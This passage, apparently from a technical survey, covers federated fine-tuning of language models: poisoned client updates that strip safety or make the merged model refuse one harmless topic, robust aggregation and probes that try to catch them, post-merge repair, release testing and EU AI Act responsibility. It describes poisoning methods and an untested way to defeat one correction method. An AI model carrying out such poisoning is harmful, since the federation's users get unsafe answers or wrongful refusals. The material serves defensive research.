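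The cosine similarity is then about 0.50 between two honest updates and about 0.49 between an honest and a hostile one, a difference that the noise can easily hide. Krum would barely distinguish them either. But the two groups are 20 standard deviations apart along the one informative direction, so a probe using that direction would almost never be wrong. The labels are there to help find this direction, which is the hard part.

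Timing may also have contributed. Ye, Chai and colleagues compared updates at round 100, but the probe was trained on the first ten rounds, and its precision on ordinary updates declines in later rounds.

The more important uncertainty is what the probe learnt. Tao and colleagues trained it on updates from the same datasets they later used in the attack, though they excluded overlapping examples. The probe may have learnt to recognise training on harmful answers in general, or only to tell the datasets apart, for instance by the length or style of their answers.

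A test on unseen data could distinguish between these explanations. The researchers would train the probe on one source of harmful data and test it on another, and would also test it on a kind of honest data left out of its training. They should include honest clients that train on refusals to the same harmful requests. If the probe flagged those clients, it would be reacting to the requests rather than to compliance with them. Including honest clients with medical, financial and security data would show how often the probe raises false alarms in a mixed group. If it passed all of these tests, the researchers would have much better reason to use it against an attacker whose data the server has never seen.

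The closest existing evidence is discouraging. Al Mamun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, a classifier trained on a large collection of clean and poisoned adapters. They added examples of their own attack to its training data, then tested it on ten adapters poisoned by the same attack with different targets. PEFTGuard classified all ten as clean, although it did detect adapters poisoned by more familiar methods. The sample was small, and it consisted of finished adapters rather than updates from federated training. But if labelled examples of one attack don't help a classifier detect a close variant, we can't assume it will detect an entirely new attack.

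### An attack that leaves the safety score high

Al Mamun and colleagues' attack makes the model less helpful instead of more harmful. The hostile client wants the shared model to refuse questions about one harmless topic or group of people but otherwise behave normally. It controls its own training data and, in a stronger version, also how much weight its local training gives each example.

The experiments used the ten-client federation described earlier, with all ten clients taking part in every round. Without an attack, the merged model had a safety score of 95. With one hostile client, it refused an average of 59% of questions on the chosen topics under the basic attack and 66% under the stronger one. The table shows results for two hostile clients that targeted questions about the US Democratic Party. Each cell lists the result for the basic attack first, then the stronger one.

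| Defence | Refusals on the topic | Refusals on other topics | Safety score (MD-Judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% / 98% | 13% / 2% | 92.5 / 90 |
| Multi-Krum | 92% / 96% | 11% / 2% | 91 / 89 |
| FreqFed | 94% / 97% | 10% / 3% | 91 / 89.5 |
| Mesas | 93% / 96% | 8.5% / 5% | 90 / 87 |
| AlignIns | 91% / 94% | 7% / 4% | 88 / 85 |

None of the four defences made much difference. Sampling can't explain Multi-Krum's failure, because no round had a hostile majority and Krum's condition was met ($2 \times 2 + 2 < 10$).

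To show why refusal is so easy to extend, Al Mamun and colleagues measure the necessary change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities before and after training. Raising the probability of some kind of answer from $p$ to $q$ costs at least

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If the model already refuses a question 5% of the time, raising this to 90% requires a KL divergence of 2.4 nats from its original output distribution. Getting it to give a new kind of answer 90% of the time, when that answer initially has a probability of 0.1%, requires at least 5.9 nats. These figures measure changes in probabilities, not parameters, but the reported measurements also found that the poisoned updates were closer to the previous round's shared model than the honest updates were. A rule that rejects large changes would therefore have been more likely to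 reject the honest clients.

The results also show why a group shouldn't rely on one safety score, because it can't detect wrongful refusals. If the three clients had set a minimum safety score of 85, every model in the table would have passed. The average refusal rate on other topics could also miss the problem.

The damage can be serious for a hospital. In an experiment without federated training, Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data for an adapter and then fine-tuned it on medical conversations. The assistant refused 23% of questions from patients described as South Asian, but far fewer of the same questions from other patients.

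The clients could look for this by asking the same harmless questions about many groups and topics and comparing the refusal rates. If the model refuses 95% of questions on a targeted topic and 5% on others, and the answers are independent, three questions per topic would produce at least two refusals 99% of the time on the targeted topic and less than 1% of the time on any other. A thousand questions would therefore cover 333 topics. But the test can detect an attack only on the topics it covers, and a weaker attack would take many more questions to detect.

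### Honest clients that look hostile

Robust rules can exclude honest clients even when nobody is attacking. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) calls rules such as Krum and the median "middle-seeking", because they discard unusual updates as outliers. In its experiment on handwritten digits, which had no hostile clients, two of the ten digits were much more common than the rest, and the model learnt only those two. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) shows more generally that existing rules can fail to converge when clients have different data.

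In the toy example with one parameter, the bank's optimum is 0.2, the hospital's 0.5 and the software firm's 0.9. If they send these values to the server, the median is 0.5, so the hospital alone determines the result. The adapted Krum compares each client with its nearest neighbour. The bank and the hospital are 0.3 apart and the firm is 0.4 from the hospital, so the rule picks either the bank's or the hospital's value and discards the firm's, even though the firm is honest.

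Weighting clients by dataset size gives more power to those with more data, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* points out that whether a weighted robust rule breaks down then depends on the share of the data that hostile clients hold, not on the number of hostile clients. The software firm has 5,000 of the 10,000 examples. With one more, it would hold a majority, and the data-weighted median would always be the firm's own value, whether or not the firm was honest.

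Ye, Chai and colleagues trained a language model with ten clients, four of them hostile, on five kinds of data. Krum gave two of the honest clients no weight and still gave some to hostile ones. When all ten clients were honest and held the same kind of chat data, the robust rules scored between 40.00 and 46.15 on MD-Judge, close to FedAvg's 43.27. These rules therefore seem to do little harm when clients are alike, but clients such as a bank and a software firm differ from each other.

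Combining several protections can also harm small groups of unusual clients. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) studied models that detect attacks on computer networks. When clients added random noise for privacy and the server used robust aggregation, detection of rare attack types dropped sharply once the share of hostile clients reached a point somewhere between 20% and 40%. The paper suggests that the noise scatters the honest minority's updates, which makes the robust rule suppress them even more.

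Bucketing is one partial remedy. The server randomly groups updates into small buckets and averages each bucket before applying the robust rule, so that no client's unusual update stands alone. The drawback is that one hostile update affects its whole bucket. If the server randomly pairs ten clients and three are hostile, there is a two-in-three chance that three of the five pairs contain a hostile client, although the other client in each of those pairs is honest.

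Screening can also conflict with fairness rules that favour badly served clients. In *FUSE* (2026), each client multiplies its update by a power of its loss, so that the model improves most for the clients it serves worst. A hostile client could enlarge its update in the same way, and the server can't tell the two apart by size alone. FUSE judges updates using a small trusted dataset on the server, and it rejected between 0% and 9.7% of honest updates from high-loss clients. Screening could therefore weaken the protection that adaptive weighting gives a minority.

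Safe-FedLLM's false alarm rate depends strongly on which of its detection levels is used. The shadow level wrongly flagged at most 0.57% of honest cases, while the step level flagged 4.75% to 18.28% and the client level 2.5% to 17.24%. False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. At a false alarm rate of 7.5%, a group of 100 clients with one hostile member would get about seven false alarms for each correct one. All the honest clients in these tests had ordinary chat data, so even the shadow level's low rate may not apply to clients with unusual work.

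A better classifier wouldn't necessarily help the software firm, because its exploit examples are just what a probe for harmful training should detect. The server can use the updates to infer what a client taught the model, but not why. For three organisations with a contract, it would make sense to reduce the firm's client weight for the round after an alarm and ask to see some of its examples before deciding whether to exclude it. When a server trains with a million phones, there is no one to ask, so its operator has to accept either more wrongful exclusions or more missed attacks.

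## Repairing and testing the merged model

If screening misses an attack, the server can still retrain the merged model before releasing it. The server doesn't need to know which client caused the damage or whether it was deliberate. This repair also works with secure aggregation, because the server changes only the merged model.

### Fine-tuning after the last merge

After six robust merging rules had failed against their attack, Ye, Chai and colleagues had the server fine-tune the merged adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some were safety examples, and the others paired an ordinary request with a helpful answer, to keep the model useful. The researchers compared three sources of examples:

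- an existing dataset;
- another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which wrote both the requests and the answers;
- the merged model itself, used in the same way.

The server generates safety examples by prompting the model for questions that a malicious user might ask. It then gives each question back to the model with a note that the question is dangerous and needs a safe response.

Each cell below gives the MD-Judge safety score on AdvBench, followed by the MT-Bench score out of 10. The columns show the source of the honest data, then the source of the harmful data.

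| Model | LMSYS-Chat, public | WildChat, public | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.15 / 4.19 | 43.27 / 4.75 | 66.15 / 4.19 | 43.27 / 4.75 |
| Attack, no repair | 25.96 / 4.14 | 12.31 / 4.54 | 11.35 / 4.19 | 5.78 / 4.40 |
| Repair: existing data | 44.23 / 4.11 | 17.50 / 4.85 | 34.32 / 4.19 | 13.27 / 4.61 |
| Repair: another model | 84.23 / 4.23 | 82.12 / 4.33 | 83.08 / 4.18 | 72.50 / 4.13 |
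| Repair: merged model | 72.88 / 3.73 | 57.69 / 4.39 | 72.69 / 3.89 | 62.12 / 4.33 |

Examples from another model worked best, making the merged model safer than it had been without an attack. The merged model's own examples also worked well, although they lowered the MT-Bench score by up to 0.4. The success of its own examples suggests that the attacked model could still write safe answers when warned, and that the repair taught it to do so without the warning.

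The ranking of the other two sources, existing data and the merged model's own examples, depends on the judge. In the first column, existing data scored higher under phrase matching, by 68.65 to 62.69, but almost 29 points lower than the model's own examples under MD-Judge. A reward model used as a third judge gave the same ranking as MD-Judge.

After repair, the choice of merging rule hardly mattered. With examples from another model, FedAvg and the six robust rules all scored between 82.31 and 88.08 in the first setting. Repair also helped when there was no attack. With honest WildChat data, it raised the safety score from 43.27 to 74.62, but the MT-Bench score fell from 4.75 to 4.24.

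These results come from a base model without earlier safety training. The server also generated its harmful requests by prompting for plain dangerous questions, which is roughly what AdvBench contains. The experiments don't show whether the repaired models would resist role-play attacks or how often they refuse harmless requests.

### What repair costs

*PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) tested repair on chat models that already had safety training. It first tried robust merging with Phi-3.5-Mini, using 12 honest and three hostile clients. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench, which were 1.3% before training.

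| Merging rule | Honest data: medical | Honest data: maths | Half medical, half maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

ClippedClustering shortens unusually long updates, groups the updates by direction and keeps the larger group. It stopped the attack when the honest clients all had the same kind of data but failed when their data differed, perhaps because the groups then reflected subject matter instead of intent. The hospital, the bank and the software firm have different kinds of data, so they have good reason to plan for repair.

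In the repair experiment, nine clients trained on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Three hostile clients in the early rounds raised attack success to as much as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. Further rounds of honest medical training made little difference. Three "alignment clients" then took over for the last four rounds and trained only on conversations about harmlessness, which brought attack success below 10%.

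The abstract describes a significant loss of accuracy on the target task, but the detailed results show a smaller one. Llama-3.2-3B lost up to 3% on MedQA, the task the clients had trained for. It lost 20% on MetaMathQA, a maths test unrelated to their training.

The two studies therefore agree more than they first seem to. Ye, Chai and colleagues also tested a skill that clients had trained, using clients whose data was half programming examples. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the attacked model solved 14.63% before repair and 17.68% after, a difference of five problems. Their study included no exact test of a skill that the clients hadn't trained, and MT-Bench could easily miss a loss in maths.

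Some of the difference is probably real, though. Li, Ngai and colleagues used no ordinary examples in the repair phase, so nothing in that phase trained the model to keep its other skills. Their learning rate of 0.001 was also 20 times the initial rate in the other study's federated training. The starting models differed too. Llama2-7B had no instruction training, and Mistral's answers may have taught it to respond better, whereas the chat models already had skills that the repair could damage.

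The lack of ordinary examples seems the most likely cause, although neither study varied these factors separately. A comparison of repair methods by Seth and colleagues also suggests this. One method that did nothing to preserve the model's skills reduced its score on school maths to zero, while several others increased refusals without lowering the reported task scores. The three clients should therefore include ordinary examples from all their fields in the repair data, as well as examples of general skills, such as arithmetic, that none of them trains.

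### Repairing every round, or when nothing is wrong

The server can also repair the model after every merge. *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (Noh and Baek, 2025) uses constitutional AI for this, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and then trains on the revisions. Noh and Baek limited each repair to 50 training steps, which cut the time from 80 minutes to 3.2. Twenty simulated clients trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 50 rounds on data in which 30% of the answers were harmful. They measured safety by phrase matching on AdvBench.

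| Model | Safety score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.6 | 6.8 |
| Federated training | 72.5 | 2.7 |
| With a filter on clients' data | 81.2 | 2.4 |
| With repair every round | 96.2 | 5.8 |
| With both | 96.3 | 6.1 |

Repair reversed most of the damage from federated training, but the final model was still worse than the starting model on both measures. Judged by these tests alone, the clients would have done better not to train. Comparing a repaired model only with the damaged one can hide this. The repairs also took longer than the federated training itself, about 160 minutes in total compared with 140.

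Repair can even damage a model that doesn't need it. In experiments without federated training, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026, *The Art of (Mis)alignment*) trained chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to be unsafe and then repaired two of them. Most of the attacks failed on Gemma 2, and in those cases some repair methods, including ordinary LoRA training on safe answers, made it less safe. The server should therefore test the merged model before deciding whether to repair it.

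DPO generally restored the most safety in that study but lowered Llama 3.1's general performance. It was not the best method when the attacker had used LoRA, as federated clients usually do. The types of harm that remained after repair depended mainly on the repair data, so if the bank cares most about fraud, the repair set needs plenty of fraud examples.

A repaired model can be made unsafe again. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that 13 harmful examples were enough to undo much of Llama 3.1's safety training. Any client that receives the parameters could do the same to its own copy.

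### Correcting the adapter without retraining

A faster approach is to edit the parameters directly. If a developer has published a model both before and after safety training, the difference between the two versions gives a rough picture of what that training changed:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Task arithmetic adds a multiple of such a difference to the damaged model. This takes seconds, but the result depends heavily on the size of the multiple, called the strength. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 medical consultations, which lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. Task arithmetic at a strength of 0.2 raised the rate to 72.0% and barely changed medical accuracy. At full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5% and medical accuracy fell from about 51% to 20.7%. A group that doesn't test the model after such an edit could release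 one much worse than the model it tried to repair.

CSULoRA, from Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrinks the parts of an adapter that have little in common with $V$. For each matrix, it finds the main input and output directions of $V$, enough to account for 95% of its squared size. It then splits the adapter's change into four blocks, depending on whether each part lies inside or outside those directions on the input side and on the output side. The block that lies inside on both sides stays as it is. The method multiplies each of the others by

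$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_b}, \qquad \lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{\text{inside}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}}$$

where $E$ is the sum of a block's squared entries. This factor is the exact solution to a compromise between staying close to the original adapter and penalising the size of the three outer blocks. Finally, the method compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

Suppose the inner block accounts for 50% of an adapter's squared size and the three outer blocks for 20%, 20% and 10%. The denominator is then 55, and the outer blocks keep 73%, 73% and 85% of their length. If the inner block instead accounts for 5% and the outer blocks for 10%, 10% and 75%, the denominator is 10, and the largest block keeps only 12% of its length. The correction is therefore strongest when most of the adapter lies outside the directions of $V$.

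Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested it on single models fine-tuned with 19,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. Each cell gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, then the average score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.69% / 73.57% | 2.50% / 76.50% |
| Fine-tuned, no correction | 60.58% / 82.96% | 48.85% / 84.42% |
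| SafeLoRA | 62.12% / 80.89% | 4.04% / 85.06% |
| RESTA | 5.19% / 66.47% | 6.54% / 63.57% |
| CSULoRA | 1.73% / 79.20% | 1.35% / 85.78% |

SafeLoRA removes everything outside the chosen directions in selected layers, and RESTA is a form of task arithmetic. CSULoRA was the only one of the three that restored safety in both models and kept most of what they had learnt. But the safety scores come from phrase matching, which can be very inaccurate, and the test requests were plainly worded.

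Nobody appears to have tried CSULoRA on a merged adapter. The server could apply it even with secure aggregation, provided it had both published versions of the model. However, an adapter trained over 100 rounds by varied clients may have a different structure from one trained in a single run. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also warn that $V$ is only a proxy for safety, since it includes everything else that changed between the two versions.

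A hostile client could also exploit the formula, because it depends on which directions a change uses but not on the change's sign. An update equal to $-V$ would turn the safety-trained model back into the base model, yet it lies almost entirely inside the directions that CSULoRA preserves. A low-rank adapter can only approximate $-V$, but an attacker with the published models could compute that approximation. Until someone has tested this attack, the correction is better suited to accidental damage than to sabotage.

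### What the server can't see

*CQSA* (2026) notes that secure aggregation limits the server's ability to detect corrupt updates. This mainly makes it harder to identify which client caused a failure. The server can still test the merged model, but it can't see what the clients' users ask or how their copies of the model respond, so it may not test for the failures that matter to them.

Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, a paper at the data-mining conference KDD, argue that privacy protections make some kinds of damage especially hard to detect. They describe six:

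| Level | Failure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Amplified bias | The merged model treats demographic groups more unequally than the starting model did |
| Data | Confidence miscalibration | The model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy |
| Model | Fairness collapse | The model serves some clients much worse than others |
| Model | Adaptation misalignment | Training for a narrow task damages general skills or safety |
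| System | Out-of-domain degradation | A model specialised for one client does badly on another's data |
| System | Alignment erosion | Small losses of safety build up over many rounds |

Oh and Bui also reviewed twelve benchmarks, six for federated learning and six for the behaviour of ordinary models. None of the federated benchmarks measures alignment erosion directly, and only FedLLM-Bench covers it in part. Four of the other six measure it directly, but they require access to the model. Oh and Bui acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement.

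The paper presents an argument and a classification but no experiment, so it provides no evidence of how often these failures occur or how long they stay hidden. Its argument is also stronger for personal models that never leave the clients than for one shared model. The hospital, the bank and the firm could already have the server run HarmBench on the merged model, but they would still lack a test of how the model handles the hospital's own questions.

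Alignment erosion is easy to miss if the server compares each model only with the previous one. If the safety score fell by 0.1 points per round, the model would lose 10 points over 100 rounds. But each round's drop would be too small to distinguish from noise on AdvBench, which has 520 requests, so that one answer is worth 0.19 points.

### Averages and small samples

A safety score averaged over clients can hide a serious failure, just as an average cost can. Suppose 97 of 100 clients see safe answers to 98% of harmful requests, and the other three see them only 60% of the time:

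$$\frac{97\times 98\% + 3\times 60\%}{100} = 96.9\%$$

The group's average would comfortably pass a minimum of 95%, even though three clients get unsafe answers to two in five harmful requests. If all 100 clients were at 98%, the average would be only 1.1 points higher.

A perfect result on a small test can also be misleading. If a model fails on a share $p$ of requests, the chance that it passes $n$ independent requests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For $n = 300$, this chance falls to 5% at

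$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

If the merged model handles 300 harmful test requests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 harmful requests a year would produce about 1,000 unsafe answers. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the group would need about 3,000 test requests without a failure. The test requests must also be independent and similar to those that users will make. Ten questions, each in 30 slightly different wordings, provide much less evidence than 300 different questions.

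Allowing a few failures and reporting the upper limit on the true failure rate makes more sense than requiring a perfect score. With six failures in 300 requests, for example, the true rate could be as high as about 3.9%. If a perfect score were required, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass one test of 300 requests 74% of the time. If the group ran such a test for each of 14 types of harm, the model would pass them all only 1.5% of the time.

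### A release test

The three clients could agree on a test like the one below before they train. The limits are only examples, and the group would have to set stricter ones for the most dangerous requests.

| What to measure | Requests | Who runs it | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, by type | 300 held-out requests for each type | Server | At most 6 unsafe answers per type |
| Harm in local use | 50 of each client's own prompts | Client | At most 5 unsafe answers per client |
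| Change since the start | The server's harmful requests | Server | No type clearly worse than in the starting model |
| Excessive refusal | 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous | Server and clients | At most 15 refusals |
| Usefulness | Each client's tasks and some general skills | Server and clients | No worse than the starting model |

The held-out requests should play no part in training, repair or choosing settings. They should exclude exact duplicates of the training data and also requests close to it in meaning, which Zhang, Li and colleagues removed from their test questions. The set should include role-play and repeated attempts as well as plain questions, because repair data containing only plain questions may not help with other kinds of request.

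Each type of harm should also be tested separately after repair. When Seth and colleagues repaired their loan model, its refusal rate on general harmful requests rose to 93.5%, slightly above its original level. But it refused only 4.2% of requests that invited unfair lending, about half its original rate. The general score alone would have suggested a complete recovery, even though 91.7% of the lending answers still justified decisions by attributes such as sex or religion.

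Clients can run the local tests without showing their prompts to the server. To avoid the problem with averages, each client could report a 1 if it found more than five unsafe answers among its 50 and a 0 otherwise. Secure aggregation would then show the server how many clients failed but not which ones. In the example with 100 clients, the three badly served ones would almost certainly report a failure, and there is less than a 6% chance that any of the other 97 would do so by mistake. All clients would need the same judge, and a dishonest client could still send a false report. With only three clients, hiding who reported a failure would achieve little, since they would have to discuss it anyway.

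To compare the merged model with the starting model, the server should test both on the same requests, with the same judge and settings, and count the answers that changed between safe and unsafe. Suppose that among 500 requests, 20 answers went from safe to unsafe and five went the other way. If training had made no real difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and at least 20 of the 25 changes would be from safe to unsafe only about 0.2% of the time. The overall safety score would have fallen by only three percentage points, which might seem small.

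Repair can also push refusals above their original level. In one of Seth and colleagues' comparisons, Llama-3.1-8B refused an average of 80.3% of harmful requests before training on code, 51.1% afterwards and 98.6% after one kind of repair. Their software separately scores refusals of requests that sound alarming but are harmless, to show whether a model has become too cautious. For the three clients, this part of the test should include doctors' questions about overdoses, the bank's questions about how frauds work and the software firm's requests for help with legitimate security work.

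If the model fails, the server can repair it and test it again, but it should use new requests each time. Otherwise, whoever chooses the repair data can tailor it to the failures they have seen. Even with new requests, a model with a 30% chance of passing each test has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests if the repairs achieve nothing. If repeated repairs don't work, the group can keep using the starting model.

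### What operators of deployed systems have published

Operators of deployed federated systems have published almost nothing about safety after merging. The most detailed recent account is *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Google trains models for its Android keyboard, Gboard. The paper reports privacy, training time, the number of participating devices and typing quality, but no test of harmful or biased output. In a live experiment with 3.5 million devices in each group, for example, Google measured typing speed and how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions.

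This is understandable for a keyboard. The models have up to 10 million parameters and suggest the next word or correct a typing error, so they can't write an exploit. The other deployments that Daly and colleagues mention include speech recognition at Apple, medical records at hospitals and fraud detection at banks, but none of these is a chat assistant. No operator appears to have published a safety score for a merged language model that answers open-ended requests, so there is no evidence on whether the results from simulations hold in practice.

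The Google system suggests a way to reconcile privacy with auditing. Devices now upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates and hiding them with secure aggregation. The server can decrypt the data only inside protected hardware running an approved program. Before uploading, a device checks that the programs allowed to use its data appear in a public log, where outsiders can also inspect them.

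Daly and colleagues write that such programs can evaluate models as well as train them. An approved program could therefore run a merged model on users' own requests, judge the answers and release only the totals for each type of harm. Daly and colleagues don't report having done this. Outsiders could check which test ran, which they can't do when a client just reports a number.

One practical obstacle is that the operator has to specify the program before devices upload their data, so an auditor who later thought of a new test would need new uploads. Daly and colleagues also note that current protected hardware has known security limitations, and that much larger models may need graphics processors inside it. The operator would probably also have to add random noise to the totals to protect individuals. With a million phones, noise of about ten in either direction would barely affect a count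 of 30,000 failures, but in a group of 100 clients it could easily hide the three that the model serves badly.

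## Deciding who sets and enforces the minimum

A release test only protects anyone if somebody has the authority to stop a release. The hospital, the bank and the software firm should settle who has that authority before they train, while none of them knows which model will fail or whose data will be to blame. They have at least six decisions to assign:

| Decision | What the group has to settle |
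|---|---|
| The number | How many unsafe answers and how many wrongful refusals the model may give |
| The test set | Who writes the requests, who judges the answers and who may see the requests in advance |
| Access to results | Whether clients see only totals or also individual answers |
| Exclusion and appeal | What evidence justifies reducing a client's weight or removing it, and who reviews that decision |
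| Changes to the floor | Who can propose a change and how many clients must agree |
| Withdrawal | Who can order everyone to stop using a released model, and which model replaces it |

Who controls the test set can matter as much as where the minimum is set. Suppose three clients each write 100 test requests about fraud, and a model passes if it gives no more than six unsafe answers in total. A model with a true failure rate of 4% would have about a 4% chance of passing if no client had trained it on the test requests. If the software firm had trained it on its own 100 requests until it handled them all safely, that chance would rise to 31%. Scoring each client's requests separately would help to expose such training, because a model with that failure rate has less than a 2% chance of handling any 100 fresh requests without a mistake.

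Access to results needs limits too. Individual answers may include working exploits, and the hospital's test prompts may describe patients. The group could give every client the totals for each type of harm but let only a small panel read the individual answers.

Whether the operator can withdraw the model depends on where it runs. If the server hosts it, the operator can switch it off. In ordinary federated learning, every client holds a copy, so the operator can only tell clients to stop using it, with the contract as its means of enforcement.

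Excluding a client doesn't remove its influence, because its past updates remain in the parameters. *Federated Learning Priorities Under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues, 2024) discusses the related case of a client that revokes consent to the use of its data. The group might then have to make the model "unlearn" that client's contribution. Some unlearning methods need the training data or a snapshot of each client's model, which a federation usually doesn't have, but others are designed to remove a whole client's contribution without access to its data. The simplest remedy is to go back to a merged model from before the client joined, but this also discards everything the model has since learned from the other clients.

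### Four ways to decide

**The server's operator decides.** This is quick, and it is clear who is responsible. But the operator would set the minimum, run the test and judge whether its own work had passed. If it earns money from each release, it has a reason to lower the minimum when a deadline approaches.

**The clients vote.** Suppose the bank would accept unsafe answers to 1% of harmful requests, the hospital 2% and the firm 5%. If each client prefers limits closer to its own, 2% wins a majority vote against any other proposal. If the firm then enrolled two subsidiaries that also wanted 5%, the winning limit would be 5%. A group that votes therefore needs strict rules about who can join.

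Voting on one type of harm at a time can also leave every client worse off. Suppose only the bank wants a strict limit on help with fraud, only the hospital wants one on leaks of patient data, and only the firm wants one on attacks against its products. Each limit loses by two votes to one, even if all three clients would prefer a model with all the limits to one with none. They would do better to vote on all three limits together.

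**Every client has a veto.** A majority then cannot force the bank to accept a risk. But the rules hardly ever change. If each client independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, three clients all accept it 73% of the time, but 50 clients all accept it only 0.5% of the time. A client that benefits from the current rule can also demand something in return for agreeing to change it.

An outside body, such as an auditor or a professional association, could set and enforce the minimum. It has no product to release, so it has less reason to set the minimum too low. But it may know little about writing exploits or treating overdoses, and it may be too cautious because it isn't harmed when the model refuses too much. If the group pays the body and can replace it, the body may become too lenient instead.

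Three organisations would probably do best to divide the authority. The operator could run the tests and halt a release on its own, but all three clients would have to agree to relax a limit. An outside body could hear appeals against exclusion, since an honest client with unusual data can easily trigger a false alarm. The limit on wrongful refusals would need the same protection as the limits on harm. Otherwise the group could keep tightening the limits on harm, and the hospital would gradually lose the answers its doctors need.

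Two medical research networks offer useful precedents for how members join, leave and release results. OHDSI, an international network for studying health records, lets each institution decide whether to join a study. Those that join run the analysis on their own data and share only summary results. In MELLODDY, ten pharmaceutical companies trained a shared model of how molecules behave, but each kept its own final layers private, so they didn't have to agree on everything the model should predict. Neither project set out to build a chat assistant, so they don't provide a minimum standard for one.

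### What the group can verify about a client

A rule is only as strong as the group's ability to check it, and the server can't read a client's objective weights from its update. In the toy example with one parameter, let the shared model be at 0.5 and let each client take one step. These three clients send back exactly the same change, +0.04:

| Objective weight on safety | Step size | Scale of the helpfulness reward |
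|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

If the minimum weight were 0.5, only the third client would comply, but its effect on the model would be no better than that of the other two. A real update has millions of parameters, but the server still doesn't know the client's data, its reward models or its gradients for each objective, so the same ambiguity remains.

A rule on weights therefore depends on trust, inspection or special hardware. An auditor could inspect a client by repeating a round of training with the client's data, program and random seed, then comparing the result with the update the client sent. If the auditor checks a random 10% of rounds, a client that cheats in 20 rounds has an 88% chance of getting caught, but one that cheats in a single round has only a 10% chance. The client would also have to keep an exact copy of the data it used in each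 round and let the auditor see it.

Attested hardware lets the server check which program a client ran without anyone seeing the client's data. The processor uses a secret key to sign a statement that identifies the program it is running, so the server can reject any update that doesn't come from the approved program. If the hardware is secure, this could show that the software firm trained with a weight of 0.5, but not that its examples were what it said they were. *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union* (Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap in systems that record each processing step on a blockchain. These records help with audits, but protecting the data against tampering remains an open problem.

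A rule on results doesn't need such checks, because anyone with the merged model can test it. The server's operator can be dishonest too, so each client should be able to run the agreed test on the copy it receives.

A failed test doesn't show who caused the failure, so a contract requiring the responsible client to pay for repairs would be hard to enforce. It would be more realistic for clients to share the cost of ordinary repairs and face penalties only for conduct an inspector can establish, such as refusing an audit or training on the sealed test requests.

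### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", which for a general-purpose model is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A federation doesn't fit this definition neatly. Woisetschläger and colleagues explain that the server controls the model while the clients control the data, so on a technical reading both could be providers. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows several organisations to be joint controllers of personal data, but the AI Act has no "joint providership".

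Woisetschläger and colleagues argue that the Act's purpose favours treating the server as the sole provider, because the Act is concerned more with the design of the whole system than with separate stages of processing. This gives users and regulators one party to hold responsible, but it also makes the server's operator responsible for data it can't see. To address this, they propose binding terms that require clients to report on their data, supported by technical checks.

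These terms could change the parties' roles under the GDPR. If the server gives clients far-reaching instructions about training and data, it may become the controller and the clients may become processors acting on its behalf. A rule that every client must filter its records or include a certain share of safety examples could contribute to this. A limit on the merged model's failures probably carries less risk, because the server can enforce it without telling the hospital how to handle patient records.

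How much responsibility clients can take also depends on the kind of federation. When the clients are phones, Woisetschläger and colleagues see almost no room for client responsibility, and they recommend isolating the training program from the rest of the device as far as possible. Hospitals and other large institutions already keep records and follow security rules, so they could take on some of the compliance work.

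The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually treat the coordinator as the provider when a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, although the consortium itself might be the provider. Each case needs its own assessment.

The coordinator and the server's operator can be different organisations. If the three clients hired a cloud company to run the server and released the model under a joint name, the Commission's examples suggest that the provider would be the consortium or its coordinator. On Woisetschläger and colleagues' reading, the provider would be the cloud company, because it operates the server. The clients should name a coordinator in their contract, which would reduce the doubt but not remove it, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can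 interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Fifty clients that each add 1%

The three clients would start from a model that someone else had trained, which raises the question of whether they would become providers by modifying it. Under the guidelines, an organisation that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

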